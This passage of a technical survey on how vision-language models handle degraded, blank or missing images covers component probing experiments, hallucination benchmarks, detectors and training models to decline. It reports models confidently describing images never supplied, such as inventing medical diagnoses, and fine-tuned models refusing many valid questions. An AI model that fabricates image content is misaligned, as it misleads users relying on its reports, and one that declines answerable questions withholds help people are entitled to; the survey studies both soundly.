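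The average loss was also much larger on real damage, 11.6 points against 3.3 on simulated damage. Part of the difference comes from 83 real images, mostly of very long pages, whose text human reviewers found illegible. Removing them raised the scores on real damage by 2.3 points on average and barely changed the ranking. The rest may be because real images had several kinds of damage at once, or because the simulation's designers chose a mild setting.

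Tests on simulated and real damage also agree about moiré patterns. These did little harm in OCR-Robust's pilot, and Gemini-3 Pro scored almost the same on photographs of screens as on scans. Silent correction also appears in both kinds of test, with Lee and colleagues' artificial typing errors and with the Uruguayan microfilm. Simulated damage is therefore a reasonable way to identify which types of system and error to worry about. To estimate the error rate for a particular archive or phone app, a developer needs a sample of its own images with careful human transcriptions, and should score names and numbers separately from ordinary words.

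## Component experiments on the vision encoder and the language model

When a model misreads a total on a blurred receipt, its accuracy score doesn't show which part failed. The vision encoder may have lost the digits, in which case the model needs a better encoder or a cleaner image. Or the encoder's output may still contain the digits in a form that the projector or language model fails to use, in which case one of those needs retraining.

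Let x̃ be the corrupted image, E the encoder, P the projector and A the correct answer, and let I(A; ·) be the amount of information that something contains about the answer. Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, so

I(A; x̃) ≥ I(A; E(x̃)) ≥ I(A; P(E(x̃)))

No stage can restore visual information that an earlier stage removed, although the language model can guess at it. If a test recovers the answer from a late stage more often than guessing would, the information must have been present at every earlier stage. A failed test at a late stage doesn't show where the information disappeared, or whether it disappeared at all.

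### How researchers test the components

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's features while they keep the model itself frozen. For features z and a fixed list of possible labels, it computes

p = softmax(Wz + b)

and learns only W and b. If it does well on new images, the features contain the label in an easily readable form. If it does badly, they may still contain the label in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

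The distance between clean and corrupted features, usually measured by cosine similarity or mean squared error, shows how far a corruption moves the encoder's output, but not whether that change affects the relevant detail.

Component replacement changes or retrains one part of the model and freezes the rest. Activation patching, a finer-grained version, runs the model on the corrupted image but replaces some of its internal values with those from the clean image. If this corrects a wrong answer, the corruption caused the error by changing those values.

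Researchers can also read intermediate layers of the language model by training a probe on each layer or by applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the encoder, the projector and the language model's output with the model's final answers.

### A test that separates the features from the projector

*Beyond Feature Fidelity* replaces LLaVA-1.5's encoder with DINOv3, an encoder trained without text. The researchers trained a new projector on clean images only to turn DINOv3's features into the tokens that LLaVA's own visual components produce. They also trained a recovery module to turn the features of corrupted images into those of clean ones. They then tested raw and recovered features, each with the projector as first trained and with a version trained further on clean and corrupted images. The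 language model stayed frozen throughout.

The scores below are for GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Each is an average over clean, moderately corrupted and heavily corrupted images.

| Features | Frozen projector (%) | Adapted projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58.99 | 59.74 |
| Recovered | 58.82 | 59.67 |

With the projector frozen, recovery changed the score by −0.17 points (95% interval −0.44 to 0.11). Adapting the projector raised the score by 0.85 points for recovered features (0.58 to 1.14) and by 0.75 points for raw features (0.53 to 0.96). After adaptation, recovery made almost no difference.

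Adding three other models and eight other question sets brought the test to 36 combinations of model and question set. Adapting the projector improved results with recovered features in 33 of them, and all three exceptions were on BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks. Recovery without adaptation helped in only 6, and it lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the counting questions of TallyQA by 5 points. With both projectors adapted, recovered features beat raw ones in 10 of the 36.

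A control experiment makes these results less convincing evidence that the projector is the weak part. Giving the projector the same amount of extra training on recovered features of clean images alone raised the GQA score from 58.82 to 59.35. That is 0.53 points of the 0.85-point gain, so most of the improvement did not require corrupted images.

The recovery module also failed to restore clean features. On a sample of GQA images, it lowered the features' cosine similarity to the clean ones from 0.988 to 0.894 and increased the squared error almost twelvefold. Its poor results therefore don't show that more faithful features are useless to an unadapted projector. A second module, trained on general photographs, raised the similarity only slightly, from 0.9829 to 0.9836 on ImageNet. On GQA, it scored 0.10 points higher than raw features with either projector.

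The corruptions caused little damage to repair. Of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, only the strongest blur clearly lowered the GQA score. With raw features and the frozen projector, the other 14 scores were between 56.8% and 61.3%.

The new encoder and projector also made the models much weaker. LLaVA-1.5 scored about 10 on TextVQA in this setup, compared with 58.2 for the ordinary model, although the scoring rules may differ. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about reading text, and they may not apply to a projector trained together with its own encoder and language model.

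### What the encoder contains and what the model extracts

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, separate the two possible failures more successfully, though only on clean charts. They first tested whether CLIP could tell correct captions from incorrect ones. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, it scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. They then built 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models on this encoder and trained them on 250,000 chart examples. They also built models on an improved CLIP, trained on about 8 million captions with deliberately wrong captions as contrasts.

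| System | FigureQA (%) | Average of ten scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP, no chart training | 51.2 | 25.9 |
| LLaVA, original CLIP frozen, chart training | 78.4 | 53.2 |
| LLaVA, improved CLIP frozen, chart training | 86.2 | 56.0 |

Chart training raised the FigureQA score by 27 points without changing the encoder, so CLIP's features must have contained much of the information that the caption test did not detect. A LLaVA model with a randomly initialised encoder failed to learn the chart tasks, which shows that the visual features were necessary, although some of the gain could come from learning which answers are common in the dataset.

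The encoder still limited accuracy. With 800,000 training examples from a single dataset, the improved CLIP kept a lead of about 1 point on two question sets and 4 points on a harder one. Liu and colleagues conclude that training the language model helps it extract more, while a better encoder raises the highest accuracy it can reach. They did not test corrupted charts, so it is unclear how blur or noise would change the relative importance of the two.

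### Probes before and after the projector

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, studied changes in an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings. They tested 21 models on simple tasks, such as naming one of 90 objects or identifying which of eight directions an arrow points in. For some of the models, they also trained linear probes on the features before and after the projector.

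| Model | Object, before (%) | Object, after (%) | Direction, before (%) | Direction, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.2 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 91.2 | 20.7 |
| InternVL | 22.1 | 13.2 | 96.4 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 22.2 | 11.9 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.6 | 65.9 | 100 | 100 |

Fan and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that most projectors irrecoverably lose information. The direction probe scored 11.7% on the output of LLaVA-1.5's projector, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Yet the complete model named the direction correctly about 40% of the time in the position test, and 15% to 18% in a separate breakdown by position. The language model receives the image only through the projector, so some information about direction must have passed through it. More likely, the projector stored the information in a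 form that the linear probe could not detect, or the probe was badly fitted.

Qwen2-VL shows the opposite effect. Its projector can't add information about the object, but it made the existing information easier to extract with a linear probe. Fan and colleagues attribute this to training the encoder and language model together.

Fan and colleagues also wrote simple scenes out as grids of text, which bypasses the encoder and the projector. In the easier version, six language models named the object 85% to almost 100% of the time. Adding background text lowered accuracy, by more than half for one model. Each of the six gave the object's coordinates correctly less than 6% of the time, so the language models can account for some spatial errors without any visual damage. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the sensitivity to context to the earlier components, but these tests don't show whether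 the same would hold for noise or compression.

### Why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model could use the information

In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 765 questions about real-world scenes. The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied at severity 5, lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

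They averaged the projector's output over all the visual tokens of an image and trained a linear probe to recognise five types of scene, such as an open road or a night drive. Corruption lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%. The researchers then adjusted each feature so that its mean μ and standard deviation σ matched those of clean images:

T(z) = μ_clean + (σ_clean / σ_corrupted)(z − μ_corrupted)

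This raised the probe's accuracy to 84.0%. Applying the same kind of correction to every visual token at the same point in the model hardly changed the answers to the real questions. The three models recovered −4%, 4% and −1% of their lost accuracy.

The probe had an easier task than the model. Recognising a night drive requires only a rough impression of the whole image, and averaging hundreds of tokens cancels much of their individual damage. A question about a road sign needs the few tokens that cover the sign. (The probe's accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers defined the scene types by grouping the clean features.)

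Another reason for caution is that a probe is trained on labelled examples for its task, while the projector and language model are used as they are. The chart experiment shows how much this matters, since features that LLaVA could barely use supported 78% accuracy after training.

Information can also remain readable after it stops affecting the answer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly on a clean image but wrongly on a blurred, noisy or dark one. They reran the model on the damaged image and, at a chosen layer of the language model, replaced the values of all the image tokens with those from the clean image.

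Replacing the image tokens at the earliest layer tested corrected 92% to 100% of the errors in seven models. At the last layer tested, it corrected at most 2%. The effect fell below half its initial level around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. By then the language model had copied the relevant information from the image tokens into the question tokens. In the five models that Bhutani and colleagues probed, probes still worked at layers where replacing the image tokens no longer helped.

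Clean tokens restore any missing information and also put it in a form that the language model can use, and either change could explain the high success rate at early layers. That rate is therefore not evidence that the encoder lost the information or that the language model is sound.

### The case for the encoder

An encoder failure is most plausible when a corruption damages each part of the picture differently. Piórczyński and colleagues measured the shift δ_it that corruption causes in token t of image i, and divided it into four parts:

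δ_it = μ + (μ_t − μ) + (m_i − μ) + r_it

Here μ is the average shift over all tokens and images, μ_t is the average at one position, m_i is the average within one image, and r_it is the remainder. The remainder made up most of the squared shift at every layer tested. For JPEG compression, motion blur and elastic stretching, it made up almost all of the squared shift even near the start of the encoder.

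They also trained a small network to predict each clean token from its corrupted version, using matched pairs of images that would not be available in real use. At the best layer, the network recovered between 9% and 24% of the lost accuracy. The corrupted token alone was usually not enough to reconstruct the clean one, at least for a network of this kind. Some of the missing detail may still be present in neighbouring tokens.

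The loss seems to be spread over the image, but each question depends on only part of the image. Piórczyński and colleagues had to restore about a third of the encoder's tokens, chosen at random, to recover half of the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise. Bhutani and colleagues instead ranked the tokens by their effect on the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, restoring about 15 of the 576 tokens by rank recovered half of what restoring all of them did, while about 127 were needed when tokens were chosen at random.

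Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy pictures with Restormer, an image-restoration network that does not receive the clean original. Among the errors that clean tokens could correct, this corrected 57% of LLaVA-1.5's and 70% of Qwen2-VL's. Restormer may have filled in some plausible detail from its training, but the result suggests that the encoders failed to use information that was still in the noisy image.

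Tests of CLIP without a language model also support this case. Adachi and colleagues found that corruption bunches CLIP's image vectors together. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding by Bao and colleagues that differences within and between classes shrink as severity increases. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and warping disturb the encoder's patches, which would place those losses in the encoder too, but they tested only complete models.

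### The case for the projector

A projector failure is most plausible for smooth changes that affect the whole image in a similar way, such as fog or reduced contrast. Suppose such a change adds the same vector μ to every token. A linear projector then produces

W(z + μ) + b = (Wz + b) + Wμ

Subtracting Wμ from b would remove the error completely without changing the encoder. Retraining the projector could therefore correct such a shared shift, but not damage that differs unpredictably from token to token.

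Piórczyński and colleagues found some evidence of a shared shift. It made up as much as 30% of the squared shift near the start of the encoder for noise and contrast, but almost disappeared in later layers. Correcting several layers at once raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points for reduced contrast, 3.2 for defocus blur and 2.6 for fog, but lowered it by 1.1 for JPEG compression.

Most of these gains seem to come from correcting the encoder. Correcting only the projector's output changed the reduced-contrast results by −0.8, 2.7 and 0.0 points in the three models. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, training the projector on corrupted images added only 0.32 points to the gain from training on clean ones. The projector clearly matters for ordinary accuracy, but there is only weak evidence that it is a main cause of losses under corruption.

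### The case for the language model

The language model is most likely to cause the error when damage or an unusual detail affects only a small part of the picture and the rest suggests a familiar answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used sharp but edited pictures, such as one of an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

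Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read the count from each layer of the language model. When the model gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in half of cases for the 3B version and 62% for the 7B version. These figures are generous because a success at any intermediate layer counted. In the 3B model, replacing internal values from the ordinary picture with those from the edited one had little effect on the answer until layers 21 to 23 of 36, and the largest jump came at layer 27. The correct count was therefore often readable well before the layers that determined the answer, and those layers favoured the familiar count.

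In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) used software to blur the part of the image relevant to each question, then measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. On 83 examples where they barely changed for Qwen3-VL, probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of these examples.

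Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the change but the language model doesn't use it. However, the probes detected blur, not the answer to the question, and an encoder's output could show that a sign is blurred without preserving the words on it. The examples were also selected because one model's output barely changed, and an unchanged answer may be correct. For Qwen3-VL, the share of examples with almost no change in output fell from 42% with local blur to 6% with blur across the whole image. This kind of insensitivity is therefore less likely to explain errors under fog, noise or blur that covers the whole image.

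*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) also places the decisive step in the language model, around layers 15 to 18 of 28, but it studies images altered by an attacker. Its probe could predict from the visual features which attacks would succeed. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly circular, because success was defined using a loss computed from the same features. An attack fitted to a model may also exploit weaknesses that ordinary image corruption rarely triggers.

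Bhutani and colleagues found no sign that blur, noise and low light cause failures at different depths in the language model. On the main question set, the layer at which repair stopped working differed by at most 1.4 layers between the three. The division between encoder and language model may become less useful as designs change. Gemma 4 12B, for example, has no separate encoder and passes image patches into the language model through a single linear layer. Restoring half of its repairable answers took 74 ranked tokens at that layer but only 22 at an early layer of the language model, which suggests that the first layers may do part of an encoder's work.

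## Hallucination tests with degraded, blank and missing images

A model hallucinates when it describes something that is not in its input. Most of the component experiments used images that still contained the answer. If an experimenter destroys or removes the image, any detail the model reports must come from its language prior or from chance.

### Four conditions and the right response to each

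The right response depends on whether the image is heavily degraded, blank, pure noise or missing, but studies often treat these cases as versions of one test.

| Condition | "Is there a dog in the picture?" | "What colour is the dog?" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy degradation | yes or no if enough is visible, otherwise "I can't tell" | the colour if it is visible, otherwise "I can't tell" |
| Blank image | "No, the picture is blank" | "The picture is blank" |
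| Pure noise | "No" or "I can't tell, I see only noise" | "I can't tell, I see only noise" |
| No image | "I haven't received a picture" | "I haven't received a picture" |

A plain "no" is correct for a black square but wrong when no picture arrived.

### Adding noise step by step

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, added Gaussian noise in steps to 200 photographs for which LLaVA-1.5 reliably describes objects that are not there. They compared the hallucinated objects in each new description with those in the original. The number of hallucinated objects fell as the noise grew, mainly because the model wrote shorter descriptions. After 100 steps, most of the hallucinated objects were new. At 300 steps, when little of the picture was left, 20% of the hallucinated objects had persisted from the description of the clean image.

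Che and colleagues attribute the other 80% to visual bias, meaning that something in the image misled the model, as when a papaya leads it to report apples. To divide the remaining 20%, they used their own remedy, which blanks out the few image tokens that receive the most attention when the model names a suspect object. The remedy failed to remove 43% of these remaining hallucinations, so they attribute that share, 8.6% of all hallucinations, to the language prior.

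It is doubtful that these shares measure cause. An object can drop out of a description because the description is shorter. An object that first appears when noise has hidden the picture is also hard to attribute to the picture, so part of the 80% may come from the language prior.

### "No" answers to pure noise

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) gave two models images of pure Gaussian noise and asked them about objects. When asked where an object was, LLaVA-1.5 said it was not there 69% of the time and mPLUG-Owl2 72%. The rates fell to 15% and 16% for questions about an object's surroundings, and to 10% and 12% for questions such as "What if we removed the car from the image?"

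Seth and colleagues conclude that the models are heavily biased towards "yes". The wording probably explains part of the fall, since a question about removing a car assumes there is one and invites a hypothetical answer. The scoring also relies on negative words such as "no" and "none", so a reply that the picture is too noisy to judge could count as a "yes". The 69% figure therefore applies to one type of question and doesn't measure how often LLaVA-1.5 recognises noise.

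### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a heavily noised copy of the image to expose the language prior. It runs the model on the original image v and on the noised copy v′, then scores each possible next word y as

score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | v, q) − α · logit(y | v′, q)

where q is the question plus the text written so far, a logit is the model's raw score for a word, and α sets the strength of the correction. The method considers only words that are already fairly probable with the original image, because the subtraction could otherwise promote nonsense.

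Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a spoon. With the original image, the model gives "fork" a logit of 2.0 and "spoon" 1.8. With the noised copy, it still gives "fork" 1.9, because forks usually accompany plates, but gives "spoon" only 0.5. With α = 1, "fork" scores 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1 and "spoon" scores 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the model writes "spoon".

Che and colleagues included the method among their baselines and found little benefit in long descriptions. Compared with ordinary decoding, it lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 49.6% to 49.2%, but raised the share for Shikra, an older model, from 55.8% to 56.4%. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 81.4% to 84.7%, but so did beam search, a standard decoding method that tracks several candidate answers at once.

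The formula also implies that the method has the least effect on photographs so damaged that they contain little evidence. If v is already so noisy that its noised copy produces the same logits, the two terms combine to give the original logit, so there is no correction.

### Mirage and Phantom-0

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image completely. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image, but the message contains only text. A mirage is a reply that describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The researchers measured the mirage rate by using GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty.

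Average mirage rates were above 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro claimed to read a Texas number plate. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' own chat apps noticed the missing image more often than the same models did through the API, until the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

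In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. The prompt encouraged this behaviour by falsely stating that it had an attachment and asking for a final diagnosis. However, a failed upload inside a larger program could create the same situation without anyone noticing.

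### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The table shows results for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. The no-image accuracy was calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Model | With image (%) | No image (%) | Share kept (%) |
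|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 |
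| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 |

For Gemini-3-Pro, the image added 39.9 points on MedXpertQA and 36.7 on MicroVQA, more than the model scored without it. This contradicts the paper's statement that no-image accuracy always exceeded the gain from the image. The share of accuracy kept without images also includes lucky guesses. When the 25% expected from guessing on this four-option version of MMMU-Pro is subtracted from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its accuracy rather than 63%.

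The wording of the prompt also affects no-image scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Across 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, the model did better without that notice in 23 and worse in 5, a split that chance would rarely produce. They infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and they also asked GPT-5.1 to explain its choice when they gave the notice, which could have affected the answers. The result still matters for measures such as visual gain, because a no-image score may underestimate what a model can answer from text if the model is told that the image is missing.

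In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on thousands of similar questions, so its score is evidence of regularities in the question set rather than of medical skill.

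Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean to remove such questions. It discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions on the three benchmarks. Many questions were removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time. The procedure also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with the images restored, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

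### From missing images to damaged ones

A damaged image still contains some evidence, and it also signals to the model that an image exists. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several conditions on the same yes-or-no questions about objects. In the table below, "black" means that black masking covers 75% of the picture. "Noise" means a blend of 25% picture and 75% random noise, which the paper labels blur. The last three columns come from a repeat of the test with "unknown" as a third option.

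| Model | Clean (%) | No image (%) | Black (%) | Noise (%) | "Unknown", no image (%) | "Unknown", black (%) | "Unknown", noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 50 | 81 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 81 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 57 | 80 | 54 | 0 | 9 | 78 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 50 | 80 | 71 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 50 | 76 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Molmo-7B | 95 | 51 | 77 | 75 | 0 | 2 | 16 |

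Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" for about 80% of the noisy pictures but never when the image was missing. A high mirage rate therefore doesn't mean a model will answer confidently when a picture is very noisy. These two models also lost the most accuracy under noise, so choosing "unknown" was largely justified. LLaVA-1.5 never chose "unknown", but it answered 72% of the questions about noisy pictures correctly.

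A model can be less accurate with a damaged image than with no image, because damage can mislead the model as well as hide information. Gemma-3-12B scored 57% with no image and 54% with the noisy image.

Lan and colleagues conclude that losing fine visual detail has little effect on benchmark accuracy. Their most direct evidence is that models still reported the original object in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5) of cases after an image editor had replaced it with an unrelated one. The intact surrounding scene suggested the familiar answer, as with the edited picture of a three-legged ostrich.

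In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirage behaviour in the activations of models that had received a clean image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. They paired rewordings of the same question that led to different labels, so that probes could not infer the label from the topic. On these pairs, linear probes on two open models identified the label with 57% to 81% accuracy, depending on the benchmark and the part of the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the change in activations between the runs with and without the image were up to 97% accurate, but this is less impressive because the label itself depends on the no-image reply.

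Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from the text and ignore the image, or it may form an internal picture of what the question implies and answer from that. Corruption should barely affect the first kind of mirage, but in the second a poor image might compete with the imagined one. The evidence is indirect, in that mirages were easiest to detect on radiology questions, whose wording did not help the tested model find the right answer.

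### Detection before release

A system can check whether an image suits the question before it releases an answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested this with 19,004 examples from ten question sets and 14 models. Each question appears equally often with its own image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, and a black image. The paper labels the black images "blank/noise", but they contain no noise.

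It reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% under an ordinary prompt. These rates are shares of all examples. A quarter of the examples have the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Multiplying a rate by 4/3 gives the share of unsuitable images for which the model answered anyway. The table also gives an upper limit, calculated from the published accuracies, on the share of suitable images that each check wrongly rejected.

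| Model | Ordinary prompt: answered (%) | Model checks image: answered (%) | Model checks image: wrongly rejected (%) | Full detector: answered (%) | Full detector: wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 15 | ≤ 3 | 8 | ≤ 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 24 | ≤ 2 | 9 | ≤ 28 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 | 16 | ≤ 2 | 9 | ≤ 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98 | 10 | ≤ 31 | 8 | ≤ 27 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | almost 100 | 79 | ≤ 21 | 8 | ≤ 36 |

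Prompting a strong model to state whether the image is related, unrelated or blank prevents most unsupported answers and loses very few good ones. The full detector, which combines the model's own classification with pixel statistics and a separate CLIP encoder, catches more unsupported answers but may reject a fifth or more of valid questions. The CLIP encoder is used to measure how closely the image patches match the question at each layer, but this layer-by-layer measurement adds little. Alone, it classified 83.5% of examples correctly, compared with 82.1% for the ordinary similarity between CLIP's final image and text vectors.

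The detector recognises almost every black image. It is less accurate on incorrect images of the same type as the correct one, and on chest X-rays the CLIP measurement could not distinguish the correct image from another patient's. Miah and colleagues did not test relevant images with heavy noise, so it is uncertain how the detector would respond to them.

The ordinary-prompt rates are probably too high. A language model judged those replies only by whether they expressed doubt or mentioned a missing image, so a reply that correctly described the wrong picture could count as a mirage.

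### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the usual training loss, which is the average of −log p(A | Q, V) for the correct answer A, given question Q and image V. The lowest loss that a model can reach without using the image exceeds the lowest loss with it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is uncertainty and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If questions mostly give away their answers, this difference is small, and training exerts little pressure to look at the image.

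Their second, more general argument is that if every training question comes with a relevant image, the loss neither penalises a confident answer about a blank or irrelevant image nor rewards declining to answer. This applies only to training sets without blank or irrelevant images, and some public sets include unanswerable questions.

The proposed remedy, TIDE, first trains the projector to match questions with the right images. It then fine-tunes the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. The model learns to answer normally when given the right image and to refuse when given any of the other three. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

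To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training sets.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank (%) | Mirages, wrong image of same kind (%) | Mirages, wrong image of other kind (%) | Valid questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
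| Right and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made mirages much more common, which fits the argument about the loss. Training on blank images removed mirages only on blank images, so developers who want a model to decline to answer when a photograph is unreadable should not expect such training to be enough.

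The drawback is that the models also decline more valid questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the complete method, the share declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Prompting alone was worse on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to abstain when the image doesn't support the question cut the mirage rate to 7.0% but led the model to decline 38.0% of valid questions.

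Ahmed and colleagues also blurred valid images, which the training had not included. The share that the model declined rose from 29.2% to 63.0% with the complete method and from 22.2% to 74.8% with the second stage alone, so the tendency to decline carries over to degraded images. Without a count of how many blurred images a person could still have used, it's unclear how much of the increase was excessive.

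The mirage rates are likely overestimates. GPT-5.5 judged each reply using a caption of the image the model had received. In a check against human labels, only about 60% of the replies it called mirages were mirages. A judge like the one in *Mirage*, which reads only the reply, was right in 48% of cases. It also gave the original models higher rates, from 70.0% to 97.9%. This supports the suspicion that the ordinary-prompt rates in *Detect Before You Leap* are inflated.

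### Do internal warning signals survive?

Other detectors use signals from inside the model, such as how much of its attention goes to the image as it writes each word. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such detectors on captions for 5,000 photographs in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They kept each caption but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, then recomputed the signals. A detector that relies on the image should then do no better than chance at telling which objects had been in the photograph.

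For LLaVA-1.5-13B, two detectors based on attention hardly changed. They had mostly learned that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. Word position alone ranked a hallucinated object above a real one 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the best detector. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier and both detectors fell to near chance.

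Detectors based on the probability of each word, or on how well the image patches alone predict it, fell to chance or below with the grey image, so their scores depend on the image the model receives. The grey image is an extreme case, and the main experiments include no graded noise or blur. An attention-based detector could still score well on corrupted photographs because its score does not depend on the image, so tests of such detectors should include word position as a baseline.

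## Tests of whether models notice and report poor image quality

A blind person might photograph a medicine box with an unsteady hand and ask a model what the dose is. A useful model would identify the motion blur, rate its severity roughly as people would, and then hedge, ask for another photograph or decline to answer if necessary. These are separate abilities, so a model can call a picture blurred when asked and still state a dose with full confidence. Researchers have tested the first two abilities since 2023, but have done much less to test whether a model's judgement of image quality affects its other answers.

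### How researchers test quality judgement

*Q-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests general multimodal models on three tasks. The first has 2,990 images with multiple-choice questions, such as "Is this image clear?" or "What distortion occurs in the image?" About two thirds of the images are real photographs, and the rest are artificially distorted or computer-generated. In the second task, the model describes the quality of 499 images. A text-only GPT model compares each description with an expert's and gives it 0 to 2 points each for completeness, precision and relevance.

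In the third task, the model rates images that at least 15 people have also rated. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks n images once by the model's rating and once by the mean human rating. If d_i is the difference between image i's two ranks, and there are no ties,

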